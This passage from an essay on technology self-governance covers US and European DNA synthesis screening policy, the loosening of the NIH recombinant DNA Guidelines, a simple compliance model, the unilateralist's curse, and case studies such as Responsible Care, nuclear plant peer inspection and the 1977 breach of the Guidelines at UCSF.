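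The health department published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch and the final guidance in October 2010. Loke calls it weaker than either private standard, and Epstein and colleagues report that some people in the industry thought so too. This is mostly fair as regards the checks on DNA:

- **What counted as a match:** The guidance asked companies to follow up an order when its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. Scientists had suggested flagging every organism above a set degree of similarity, but officials thought this would take too much expert time.
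- **Which organisms:** It named only those that US law already regulated. The IGSC's protocol was no broader in this respect, since it covered agents regulated in the United States or the European Union.
- **Length:** Companies had to be able to find a dangerous stretch of 200 letters inside a longer order. The department admitted that this figure was arbitrary. It left out the short single strands that many other suppliers sold.
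- **Customers:** Here the government went further than the IGSC, with a description of the warning signs that should make a company suspicious.

The guidance was useful to the companies even where their own practices already exceeded it. Oye found that they described it to customers as a requirement, so customers annoyed by a delay would blame the government. The industry's efforts also appealed to American officials. Robert Mikulak of the State Department says in Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that a single code would help persuade other governments and companies to do the same.

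### Why the companies complied

Senior managers told Oye that screening cost them little. The companies lost a few customers, mainly by refusing nearly all orders from Iran and Pakistan. They could therefore afford to comply, but they still needed a reason to do it.

One reason was liability. A company that ignored the guidance and sold DNA that later hurt people could expect to be sued, and DNA makers lack the legal protection that American gun manufacturers have. This motive doesn't depend on whether Congress is paying attention. It is weaker in countries where people sue less, and it does little to deter a small company with few assets to lose.

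Bad publicity can hurt a company even if nobody has been harmed, as the *Guardian* story showed. It matters most to well-known suppliers and those whose customers read the newspapers, while a supplier that sells mainly on price may not mind it.

The managers also expected regulation if they did nothing, particularly in Europe. They already disliked a 2004 law in which Congress made it a serious crime to make smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine, and DNA makers worried that they might commit a felony by filling an ordinary order. The threat of bad regulation gave them a strong incentive to write something better, but such a threat weakens if years pass without a new law.

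These motives were enough for a while. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that companies widely followed the voluntary guidance. But the price of DNA was falling much faster than the price of an expert's time. By 2020, companies were telling the health department that screening had become a much larger share of their costs.

### Whether the checks work

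A supplier can follow a screening protocol and still miss a dangerous order. The *Guardian* test showed large gaps in the 2006 system, but the industry and its software have changed a great deal since. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

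That is good news about the software, but suppliers may still use an older program, ignore warnings or not screen at all. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set goals for 2030 that suggest how much remains to be done. It wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

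*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the IGSC now has 36 members with about 80 per cent of the world market, but many smaller suppliers are outside it. Honest customers choose a supplier for its price, quality and speed, and most of them will end up with an IGSC member. Someone with bad intentions would look for a supplier that doesn't check, so the remaining 20 per cent matters far more than its size suggests. In 2009, just five companies had the same 80 per cent share. If the two figures are comparable, the industry has become harder to organise.

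### From guidance to law, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the health department widened its guidance to cover RNA, single-stranded DNA, and dangerous sequences from organisms that the law did not regulate. It also said suppliers should be able to detect sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200. That month President Biden ordered federal agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, as the advisory board had recommended 17 years earlier.

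From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they met the new federal framework. This condition had barely taken effect when President Trump signed an order on 5 May telling agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system that will be fully in force in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both the suppliers and their software, so suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply. A violation can end funding immediately and block new funding for up to five years.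 One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to monitor where their laboratories buy.

This is close to the design of 1976 and has the same gap, since private laboratories and companies can still buy from whomever they like. NIST's duties also depend on funding it may not get, and a future president can change the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will now screen all their customers. They may well, because one system for everybody could be simpler than two, but that reason doesn't apply to a supplier with no federally funded customers.

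Policy in Europe is moving from the same starting point:

| Place | Main measure | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding condition, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance, October 2024 | Nobody by law; it addresses all suppliers and users |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 and still under consideration in mid-2026 | All suppliers in the EU market, if it passes |

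The rules differ less in content than in legal force. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares American, British, international and industry standards and finds they agree on the main points. Under all of them, suppliers should confirm every customer's identity and ask more questions when an order contains a dangerous sequence. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

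FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 American DNA makers and the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would bind every supplier that sells to American customers and provide for audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, one from each chamber, and pass the result early in its next term.

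Biologists lobbied against regulation in 1977, whereas DNA makers are lobbying for it. I think the difference is mostly competition.

A DNA maker that pays experts to review orders can lose business to one that doesn't, whereas a university biologist in 1977 did not lose grants to rivals who skipped the safety rules. A law requiring these reviews would make the company's competitors pay for them too.

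### What a gatekeeper needs

Funders, journals and suppliers have the most influence when they can detect breaches, when researchers need what they provide, and when nobody else offers it on easier terms, but few meet all three conditions.

| Gatekeeper | Can people do without it? | Can it see a breach? | Can others undercut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, from 1976 | Most university biologists could not; companies could | Partly, through local committees and published papers | Yes, with private money |
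| Food and Drug Administration | Not if they wanted to sell a medicine in the United States | Partly, through a company's records | No, within the United States |
| Enzyme supplier, 1974 | Probably, by buying or making enzymes elsewhere | No | Yes |
| DNA makers | Most laboratories cannot easily, though this is changing | Yes, before they ship the order | Yes, by skipping the checks |
| Journals | Academics mostly cannot; companies and governments can | Yes, but only after the work is done | Yes, if another journal will publish |

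Journals can do little to prevent dangerous experiments because editors first see the work when it is finished, as happened with the H5N1 papers. They can still discourage such experiments if researchers know in advance that no good journal will accept the results. DNA makers are better placed than any other gatekeeper to prevent them, because they can refuse an order before anyone has the material.

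Laboratories are becoming less dependent on DNA suppliers. Oye warned in 2012 that drug companies with secrets to protect preferred to make their own DNA, and that Iran and Pakistan appeared to be building facilities after suppliers had refused their orders. Strict checks can therefore push some buyers to make DNA where suppliers cannot check it. Benchtop machines now let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The 2026 policy requires new machines to refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, except for limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many machines already in use.

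## How the rules change as evidence comes in

A funder that makes a guideline binding also makes any mistakes in it binding. The organisers of the 1975 meeting expected to have misjudged some of the risks, so they planned for revision. Berg and colleagues called their risk classes "interim assignments", which scientists would raise or lower as they gained experience. They recommended annual workshops, some of them international, to reassess the hazards. They also listed questions that needed research, such as whether a bacterium carrying animal DNA could infect an animal, which they wanted answered before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

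It made sense to start with strict rules because a committee can relax them later, but nobody can recall an escaped organism. But a strict rule can also prevent the research that would show it is too strict. Fredrickson points out that the experiments the drafters held back as possibly hazardous were the ones that would eventually have to answer the questions about risk.

The 1975 statement did not specify who would decide on a revision or how much evidence they would need, and the NIH Guidelines of 1976 had much the same gap. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, the RAC, thinks this gap may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the first rules. Without an agreed procedure, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

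### What scientists learned about *E. coli*

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. They concluded that this was not a serious hazard. To start an epidemic, a gut bacterium must survive in the intestine, compete with the bacteria already there, cause disease and spread to other people. K-12 does most of these things poorly, and a single piece of foreign DNA is very unlikely to supply everything it lacks.

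Some of this reasoning was already available in 1975. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Richard Novick's working group had also considered the question. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect on it. So one change by 1977 was that people who understood gut infections had had time to discuss the problem.

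The Falmouth conclusion applied only to K-12, not to the other microbes that biologists might want to use. Even a strain that can't cause an epidemic might still pass a gene to a hardier bacterium or make a harmful protein in one technician's gut.

Tumour viruses were the other main worry. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested bacteria carrying DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. These tests needed the strictest containment. In 1977 Time described a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds, where "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses were to begin that summer. This was a sensible way round the problem Fredrickson describes, because scientists could do a suspect experiment under the strictest containment to learn whether such containment was necessary. But an experiment with polyoma is direct evidence about only that virus, and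 somebody still has to argue that others would behave the same way.

Grace also reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than expected, which was less reassuring. Under the 1975 statement, this was a reason to move experiments that relied on them up a containment level. In practice it mattered little, because if ordinary K-12 can't become a dangerous pathogen, a weakened version that survives slightly too well probably can't either. If the danger had been real, though, laboratories would have been relying on a weaker barrier than they thought.

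### How NIH loosened the Guidelines

By 1978 American scientists had done more than 250 recombinant DNA studies, and some of those who had called for the pause in 1974 said the experience had changed their minds about the risk. Even so, Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation of the rules to the end of that year. Walters suspects that Joseph Califano, the health secretary, and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator may have delayed it.

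Califano also asked NIH to add lay members to the RAC. Fredrickson at first feared that they would not understand the technical issues, but later decided that they had helped to calm the politics. The rules then loosened in several steps:

- **January 1979:** Revised Guidelines took effect. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, they eased the requirements for *E. coli* after no such experiments had produced harmful side effects. They also set out a procedure for further revisions and made researchers' own institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. Some experiments became exempt, such as those joining DNA from certain species known to exchange genes naturally.
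- **1980:** NIH reduced most work with K-12 to P1, the lowest level of physical containment.
- **1981 to 1982:** NIH exempted most of the K-12 work altogether. Local committees handled most of the little oversight that remained.

Once there was a procedure for changing the Guidelines, NIH revised them about every three months, which was still too slow for some of the people who had asked for guidelines. Early in 1979 Maxine Singer worried that the RAC was beginning to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers backed proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most.

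NIH has also tightened the rules when a new technique seemed to need it. NIH (2024) clarified the minimum containment for organisms with gene drives and gave local committees and safety officers more duties.

A much larger revision is now under way. In September 2025 NIH (2025) began a review of its biosafety oversight, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) promises to cover all biohazards while removing "red tape" for low-risk research. A comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026) includes changes in both directions:

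- The policy would extend to natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. Genetically modified plants would drop out.
- One member of a local committee could approve certain low-risk experiments on behalf of the rest, which the current rules forbid.
- Local committees must now ask NIH before lowering the containment for any project. Under the draft they could decide for themselves about moderately dangerous organisms, but NIH would have to approve the first such request for more dangerous ones.

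NIH wrote its rules in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, so they can apply to a fairly harmless bacterium with a gene from another organism but not to a natural virus that kills people. The first change corrects this. Genetic modification would still bring an experiment under the new policy, but it would no longer be the main criterion.

The government has become stricter about the most dangerous work. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy takes into account an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, research that might fall under the ban remains paused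 until the agency settles its own requirements.

### Did evidence or commerce loosen the rules?

Most of the scientists involved thought NIH relaxed the Guidelines because the risk had turned out to be small. In her history *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argues instead that competition and commercial interests drove the change, and that the tests left important questions open. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight of laboratories. In an email quoted in the group's *spineless again*, she calls the 1975 conference "an inherently political event".

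The order of events in the 1970s mostly supports the scientists. The Falmouth meeting came about eighteen months before the rules were first relaxed significantly, for *E. coli*, the organism biologists had learned most about. If companies had been in charge, they might have started with the limit on large cultures, which hindered drug manufacturers more than universities. But around 1980 the RAC was still drafting safety standards for large-scale production and reviewing proposals that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily.

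Wright's account fits the early 1980s better, because the rules loosened fastest just as biotechnology was becoming a business. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent inventions from federally funded research. Fredrickson was pleased that the RAC, a safety committee, had helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Berg himself told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products.

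Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time as the United States. This doesn't help to decide between the two accounts, because their scientists were reading the same evidence and their governments also had reason to worry about falling behind.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The evidence made it reasonable to relax the rules for K-12, and commercial interest probably affected how fast NIH moved and how much people cared about the remaining questions. Commercial pressure would have been a bigger problem if the evidence had been unfavorable. Because it was favorable, we don't know whether NIH would have kept the rules strict when industry wanted to go ahead.

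### If the danger had been real

Grace thinks the scientists at Asilomar could have coped if the experiments had looked moderately more dangerous. They already had four levels of containment, so they could have moved many experiments up a level. But they could not easily have devised anything safer than the top level, so they would have had to add the most worrying experiments to their existing list of experiments to put off.

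It is much less clear that the scientists could have stopped the whole field. They had kept to the pause and agreed not to do a few especially dangerous experiments. But Grace warns that these successes may be weak evidence, because giving up recombinant DNA entirely would have been a vastly greater sacrifice.

Grace also found signs that the group would have resisted a halt. Many participants wanted to avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. One working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, but the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Sheldon Krimsky suggests that the organisers feared an open disagreement would encourage others to take control. If so, they would have found it even harder to announce that their field was too dangerous to continue.

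Overwhelming evidence of danger might have persuaded the scientists to stop. Grace is less sure what would have happened if most of them had been moderately worried and nobody had strong evidence. Yet people usually turn to voluntary guidelines in that situation, and the events of 1975 don't show that the scientists would have stopped.

### Why a harmless outcome is weak evidence

David Baltimore returned to the subject in a 2017 talk at an NIH workshop. James Watson had wanted to go full speed ahead, and Oye, in *The Case for Proactive and Adaptive Consideration of Risks and Benefits*, sums up the puzzle: "Nothing bad happened. Was Watson right?" Oye lists three possible reasons for the harmless outcome: universities set up proper oversight, researchers acted responsibly and limited releases, and heredity and natural selection "took care of the rest". If natural selection alone would have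 been enough, the guidelines made no difference to the outcome.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little the outcome can tell us about the guidelines. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance in 1975 that the research would cause a disaster unless precautions prevented it. Suppose also that the guidelines were equally likely to be good, preventing nine such disasters in ten, or poor, preventing three in ten. The chance of a harmless outcome is then:

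- with good guidelines, 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.99
- with poor guidelines, 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.93

A harmless outcome was very likely whether or not the guidelines were good, so seeing one raises the chance that they were good only from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. It has a larger effect on the chance that the danger was real, which falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. A good safety record is therefore a better reason to relax the rules than to copy them in another field.

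Decades of harmless work with *E. coli* tell us very little about the risk that a gene drive will spread. Natural selection tends to remove burdensome genes from bacteria, but an organism with a gene drive passes the engineered gene to more than the usual share of its offspring, so the gene can spread even if it is a burden. NIH was therefore right to write separate requirements for gene drives.

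A better way to judge precautions is to count small failures. Grace suggests finding out how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories in the years after Asilomar. Oye points to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes and have no part in certifying aircraft. NIH's draft policy could make counting small failures easier in biology. Outsiders can currently get incident reports through freedom of information law, but the draft would require institutions to post every report on a public website, including those too minor to send to NIH. Researchers could then compare how often containment fails in different places, although a laboratory with few reports may be careful or may not be reporting its accidents.

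## Why people comply, and how often they do

Incident reports can't show whether precautions work unless laboratories take them. Many people follow a guideline because they agree with it or are used to it. Others will follow it only if they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it.

### A condition for compliance

Suppose a member of a field could gain something by breaking a voluntary guideline, such as finishing an experiment before a rival does. If the member cares only about personal costs and benefits, it makes sense to comply when

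gain ≤ *qS* + *dR*

Here *q* is the chance that somebody detects the breach, and *S* is the sanction that follows, such as a lost grant or a damaged reputation. In the other term, *d* is how much the breach raises the chance of government regulation, and *R* is the burden that regulation would place on the person who broke the rule.

Compliance can depend heavily on *d*. If the gain is 10, *q* is 0.5, *S* is 8 and *R* is 100, the expected sanction is 4, which is too small to outweigh the gain. In a small field, one scandal might raise the chance of a new law by 0.1. This adds 10 to the expected loss, bringing it to 14, so the member complies. In a larger field, one member's conduct matters less, so *d* might be 0.01. The expected loss is then 5, and the member breaks the rule.

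| Illustrative case | *qS* | *dR* | Total | Does the member comply for a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field, *d* = 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Large field, *d* = 0.01 | 4 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Large field, every breach detected | 8 | 2 | 10 | Only just |

The last row rests on the assumption that only a discovered breach can alarm a legislature, so *d* depends on *q*. Raising the share of breaches discovered from half to all doubles both terms, so better detection helps more than a first look at the formula suggests.

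If *d* is one divided by the number of members, then with these figures compliance fails once the field has more than 16 members. Real fields won't have such a sharp threshold, because members differ in what they stand to gain and how much they fear a law.

The member of the large field is reasoning correctly, but the result is bad for everyone else. Suppose the field has 100 members and regulation would cost each of them 100. One breach causes the field an expected loss of 100, ten times what the rule-breaker gained, but the rule-breaker bears only 1 of that loss. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes more generally that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

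The condition also leaves out much of what makes people behave well. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reviews three ways a code might work without formal penalties. Members can shame each other, which is a kind of sanction. They can come to share the code's values, so that breaking it no longer looks like a gain. They can also teach each other cheaper ways to comply.

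Shared values can strongly encourage compliance once they have had time to settle. Cook-Deegan observed in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that two generations of American researchers had come to treat the rules on human subjects as a matter of course. Many experiments would produce interesting data, but nobody does them. However, those rules had legal force and a review board in every institution, and a new guideline usually has neither.

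### The threat of regulation

The threat behind *dR* is that government will regulate a field that does not regulate itself. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. The threat works only while regulation is uncertain and unwelcome. If a law is certain to come, or certain not to, one more breach does not change its likelihood, so *d* is zero. If members would like a law, as DNA makers now say they would, *R* is negative and the prospect of a law gives them a reason to breach the guidelines.

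Recombinant DNA researchers faced a strong threat of legislation in 1977. On 7 March, the National Academy of Sciences held a symposium on how to govern the research, where protesters sang and waved a banner. Congress already had two bills before it, and 14 more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan writes that people thought a law was inevitable and were arguing only about its contents. Even so, *d* was not zero, because a scandal could have made the law much harsher.

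Cook-Deegan thinks researchers first obeyed the rules because they were worried about the hazard. Soon they also understood that a breach could damage the public's trust in them and endanger the research. This second motive probably mattered more as the evidence that the bacteria were dangerous weakened.

The threat of regulation also gives people a reason to hide breaches. A biologist who reports a colleague may prompt a law that restricts everyone in the field, including the one who reported. So a large *R* deters people from breaking the rules but may also reduce *q*. This is most likely in a small field, where members know each other and one scandal does the most damage. The small field in the table may therefore be less safe than it looks, unless someone outside the field monitors it.

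### The unilateralist's curse

Some people break a rule because they sincerely believe the forbidden step is safe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any one member can take a step that affects the others. They show that if each member acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

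Suppose the step is dangerous, and each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five actors, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent. With 50 equally careful actors, it is above 99 per cent, because there are more of them who could make the mistake.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with a similar problem in auctions. The winner valued the item more than anyone else did, and so may well have paid too much. In the same way, the person who goes ahead with a risky experiment is likely to be the one who most underestimated its danger.

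Voting largely solves the problem in this example, because the chance that three or more of the five wrongly judge the step safe is less than 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", roughly that people should defer to the group instead of acting alone. A guideline is one way to do this, because the field decides once and its members then follow the decision even when they disagree.

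Real scientists don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. If they all always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody goes ahead would stay at 10 per cent however large the group, and a vote wouldn't lower it. The true chance is somewhere between 10 per cent and the figure for fully independent judgments. I think the unilateralist's curse is still a serious problem in a large and varied field, because a few people who see things differently from the rest are enough to cause it.

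*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a good objection to applying the principle to every new idea. Most failed experiments hurt few people besides the experimenter, and it would be a mistake to make inventors wait for a majority. The objection is weaker when one person's error could be irreversible, as with mirror bacteria.

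A guideline backed by penalties can restrain even someone who is sure it is wrong. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School sat on the NIH committee that wrote the Guidelines and called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". He complained about the rules in public, but the people who worked in his laboratory told investigators that he had followed them.

### Six attempts at self-governance

Loke looked for earlier cases that might suggest whether AI companies will govern themselves, starting with 20 leads and spending an hour or two on each. Loke scored them on whether private actors were in the lead, whether those actors were trying to prevent harm to other people, and whether the effort concerned a technology. Seven cases scored well, but Loke dropped one, an early case from aviation, for lack of information.

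The remaining six were the physicists' secrecy of 1939 to 1940, the Asilomar conference of 1975, biology journals' efforts from 2001 to 2011 to limit dangerous publications, and attempts at self-governance in synthetic biology, DNA manufacturing and nanotechnology. Loke judged the first two the most successful. The journals had low to moderate success, and the efforts in synthetic biology and nanotechnology failed.

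Loke found five factors that seemed to make self-governance more likely, and the successful cases had all or nearly all of them. Most can be read as terms in the compliance condition:

- A salient risk makes people take the danger seriously, so they have less wish to break the rule. The physicists cooperated as the war grew worse, and biologists acted after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Nanotechnology had no comparable alarm.
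- The shadow of hierarchy supplies *R*. It was present in 1975 and again after 2001, when new American laws suggested that more would follow. It seems to have been absent in Szilard's case, so it isn't essential.
- A small field raises *d* and makes it easier to reach agreement in the first place. Szilard could contact many of the most influential physicists himself. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, thinks a consensus like that of 1975 would be far harder to reach now because the field has grown and competition is more intense.
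- Gatekeepers such as journals and large customers raise both *q* and *S*. Loke found no such support in synthetic biology.
- Respected scientists lend a rule authority. A few seem to be enough, since the Asilomar statement survived the opposition of James Watson and Stanley Cohen.

This is a useful list of hypotheses, but the evidence for it is limited. Four of the six cases come from biology, and several of those were reactions to the same events in 2001. Loke calls the scores highly subjective and warns that six complicated cases are too few to separate one factor from another.

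Loke also asked when self-governance arises rather than when it reduces harm, so a field could have all five factors and still write a rule that protects nobody. The physicists count as a success because they eventually agreed to withhold papers, although the best-known paper they withheld probably made little difference to the German reactor programme. The Asilomar recommendations also count as a success, although the danger turned out to be close to non-existent.

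The list also includes only cases where somebody proposed a guideline. There may have been many small fields with an obvious danger and a nervous government where nobody did. Without counting those, it is hard to know how much any of the factors raises the odds.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers better evidence on results, because the government collected pollution data both from companies that joined a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, and from companies that did not. The programme began in October 1989. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox cite the industry's own polls, which found that most people did not distinguish one chemical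 company from another.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies with the surrounding community.

But the codes did not require any particular result. A company had to work towards reducing its waste, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check the report.

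The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. In the compliance condition, *q* and *S* were both very low.

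Some scholars expected voluntary codes to bring the worst companies up to standard through peer pressure, new values and shared know-how. Others expected companies to join for the good publicity and then do little. A shared code can hide the differences between careful and careless companies, and after an accident a careless company can cite its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously.

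King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that each plant releases. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, including some years before the programme began. 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

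The method dealt with several obvious problems:

- Chemicals differ in how harmful they are, so the researchers weighted them by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
- Large plants and certain kinds of production pollute more, so they compared each plant with the emissions they would expect from its size and sector.
- Companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways nobody has measured, so some of their models compared each company with itself over time.

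The study found that companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known or specialised in chemicals, or if they polluted more than others in their sector. The last finding fits the suspicion that companies joined to deflect criticism, but the dirtiest companies also had the most to learn from joining. There was little sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

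King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster. I find this fairly convincing evidence against a large benefit, because the data covered more than 95 per cent of the industry's production and ran for six years after the programme began. It is weaker evidence against a small benefit. If members also helped their suppliers and customers to pollute less, a comparison with non-members would understate what the programme achieved. The study also could not test whether members had fewer serious accidents, which had done the most to damage the industry's reputation but are too rare to measure this way.

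The industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, an industry representative replied that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. This was partly an admission, since the original programme had lacked that kind of outside check.

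Later findings were more favourable. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems, which were reducing the amount of toxic chemicals the companies generated. King had co-written the critical study, so he had no obvious reason to favour the programme. But companies that adopt such systems may already be the ones trying hardest to cut their waste, so it is difficult to know how much the programme contributed.

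King also found that Responsible Care raised the share prices of chemical companies by reducing public concern about the industry. Barnett and King found that it lessened the spillovers from participating companies to the rest of the industry. So the programme seems to have worked well for its members as reputation management, whether or not it reduced pollution in its early years.

These benefits could weaken the programme in the long run. Companies joined because the public blamed all of them for the failures of a few. If a code calms the public and stops one company's troubles from hurting the others, then both *d* and *R* fall, and members have less reason to obey it. An industry that wants its code to last therefore needs another way to enforce it before the public loses interest.

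### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators set up a stricter system in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants, so an operator can't just grade itself. The teams include people who work at other plants and know from their own jobs what a badly run control room looks like.

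INPO can also turn to a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to give the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about twenty years is very few, perhaps because operators fixed most problems before INPO needed to go that far, or perhaps because INPO was reluctant to report its own members.

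The chemical and nuclear power industries were both reacting to a famous accident, and in both the public blamed every company for one company's failure. But nuclear operators faced real inspections and a regulator that could close a plant, so *q* and *S* were much higher for them. There were also far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and each had reason to fear that another meltdown anywhere would turn the country against nuclear power.

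INPO's members already held federal licences, and federal inspectors visited them as well. Nobody tested either form of oversight without the other, so INPO does not show that self-regulation can work on its own. INPO probably added knowledge that the government lacked, while the government supplied a penalty that INPO could not impose.

### Known breaches of the NIH Guidelines

The recombinant DNA rules were somewhere between these two cases. NIH could withdraw a grant, but it left most of the checking to the universities. The common claim that compliance was close to universal seems to be true of the 1974 pause, for which Cook-Deegan also found no known violation. But there were documented breaches of the Guidelines that followed at three or more American universities between 1977 and 1980.

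The first was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a new plasmid made at the university, but researchers were not allowed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. Two postdoctoral researchers used it anyway, Axel Ullrich to clone the rat gene for insulin and Peter Seeburg to clone the one for growth hormone.

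This began as a misunderstanding. Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. He had heard about the committee's decision second-hand, by telephone. Hearing news this way was normal at the time, because scientists were racing each other and the NIH office in charge was, by its own account, "desperately understaffed".

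How long the misunderstanding lasted is less clear. Cook-Deegan writes in one place that the researchers learned of the violation on 1 March, and in another that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene. If the earlier date is right, the work continued for almost a month after he knew.

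William Rutter, the head of the laboratory, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference, without mentioning the earlier attempt.

The public learned of it on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so quickly under such strict rules, when a team at Harvard was taking much longer. Rivals are good at noticing suspiciously fast work because they know how long the experiment should take. They also gain if a competitor gets into trouble, which may outweigh their fear of bringing regulation on the whole field.

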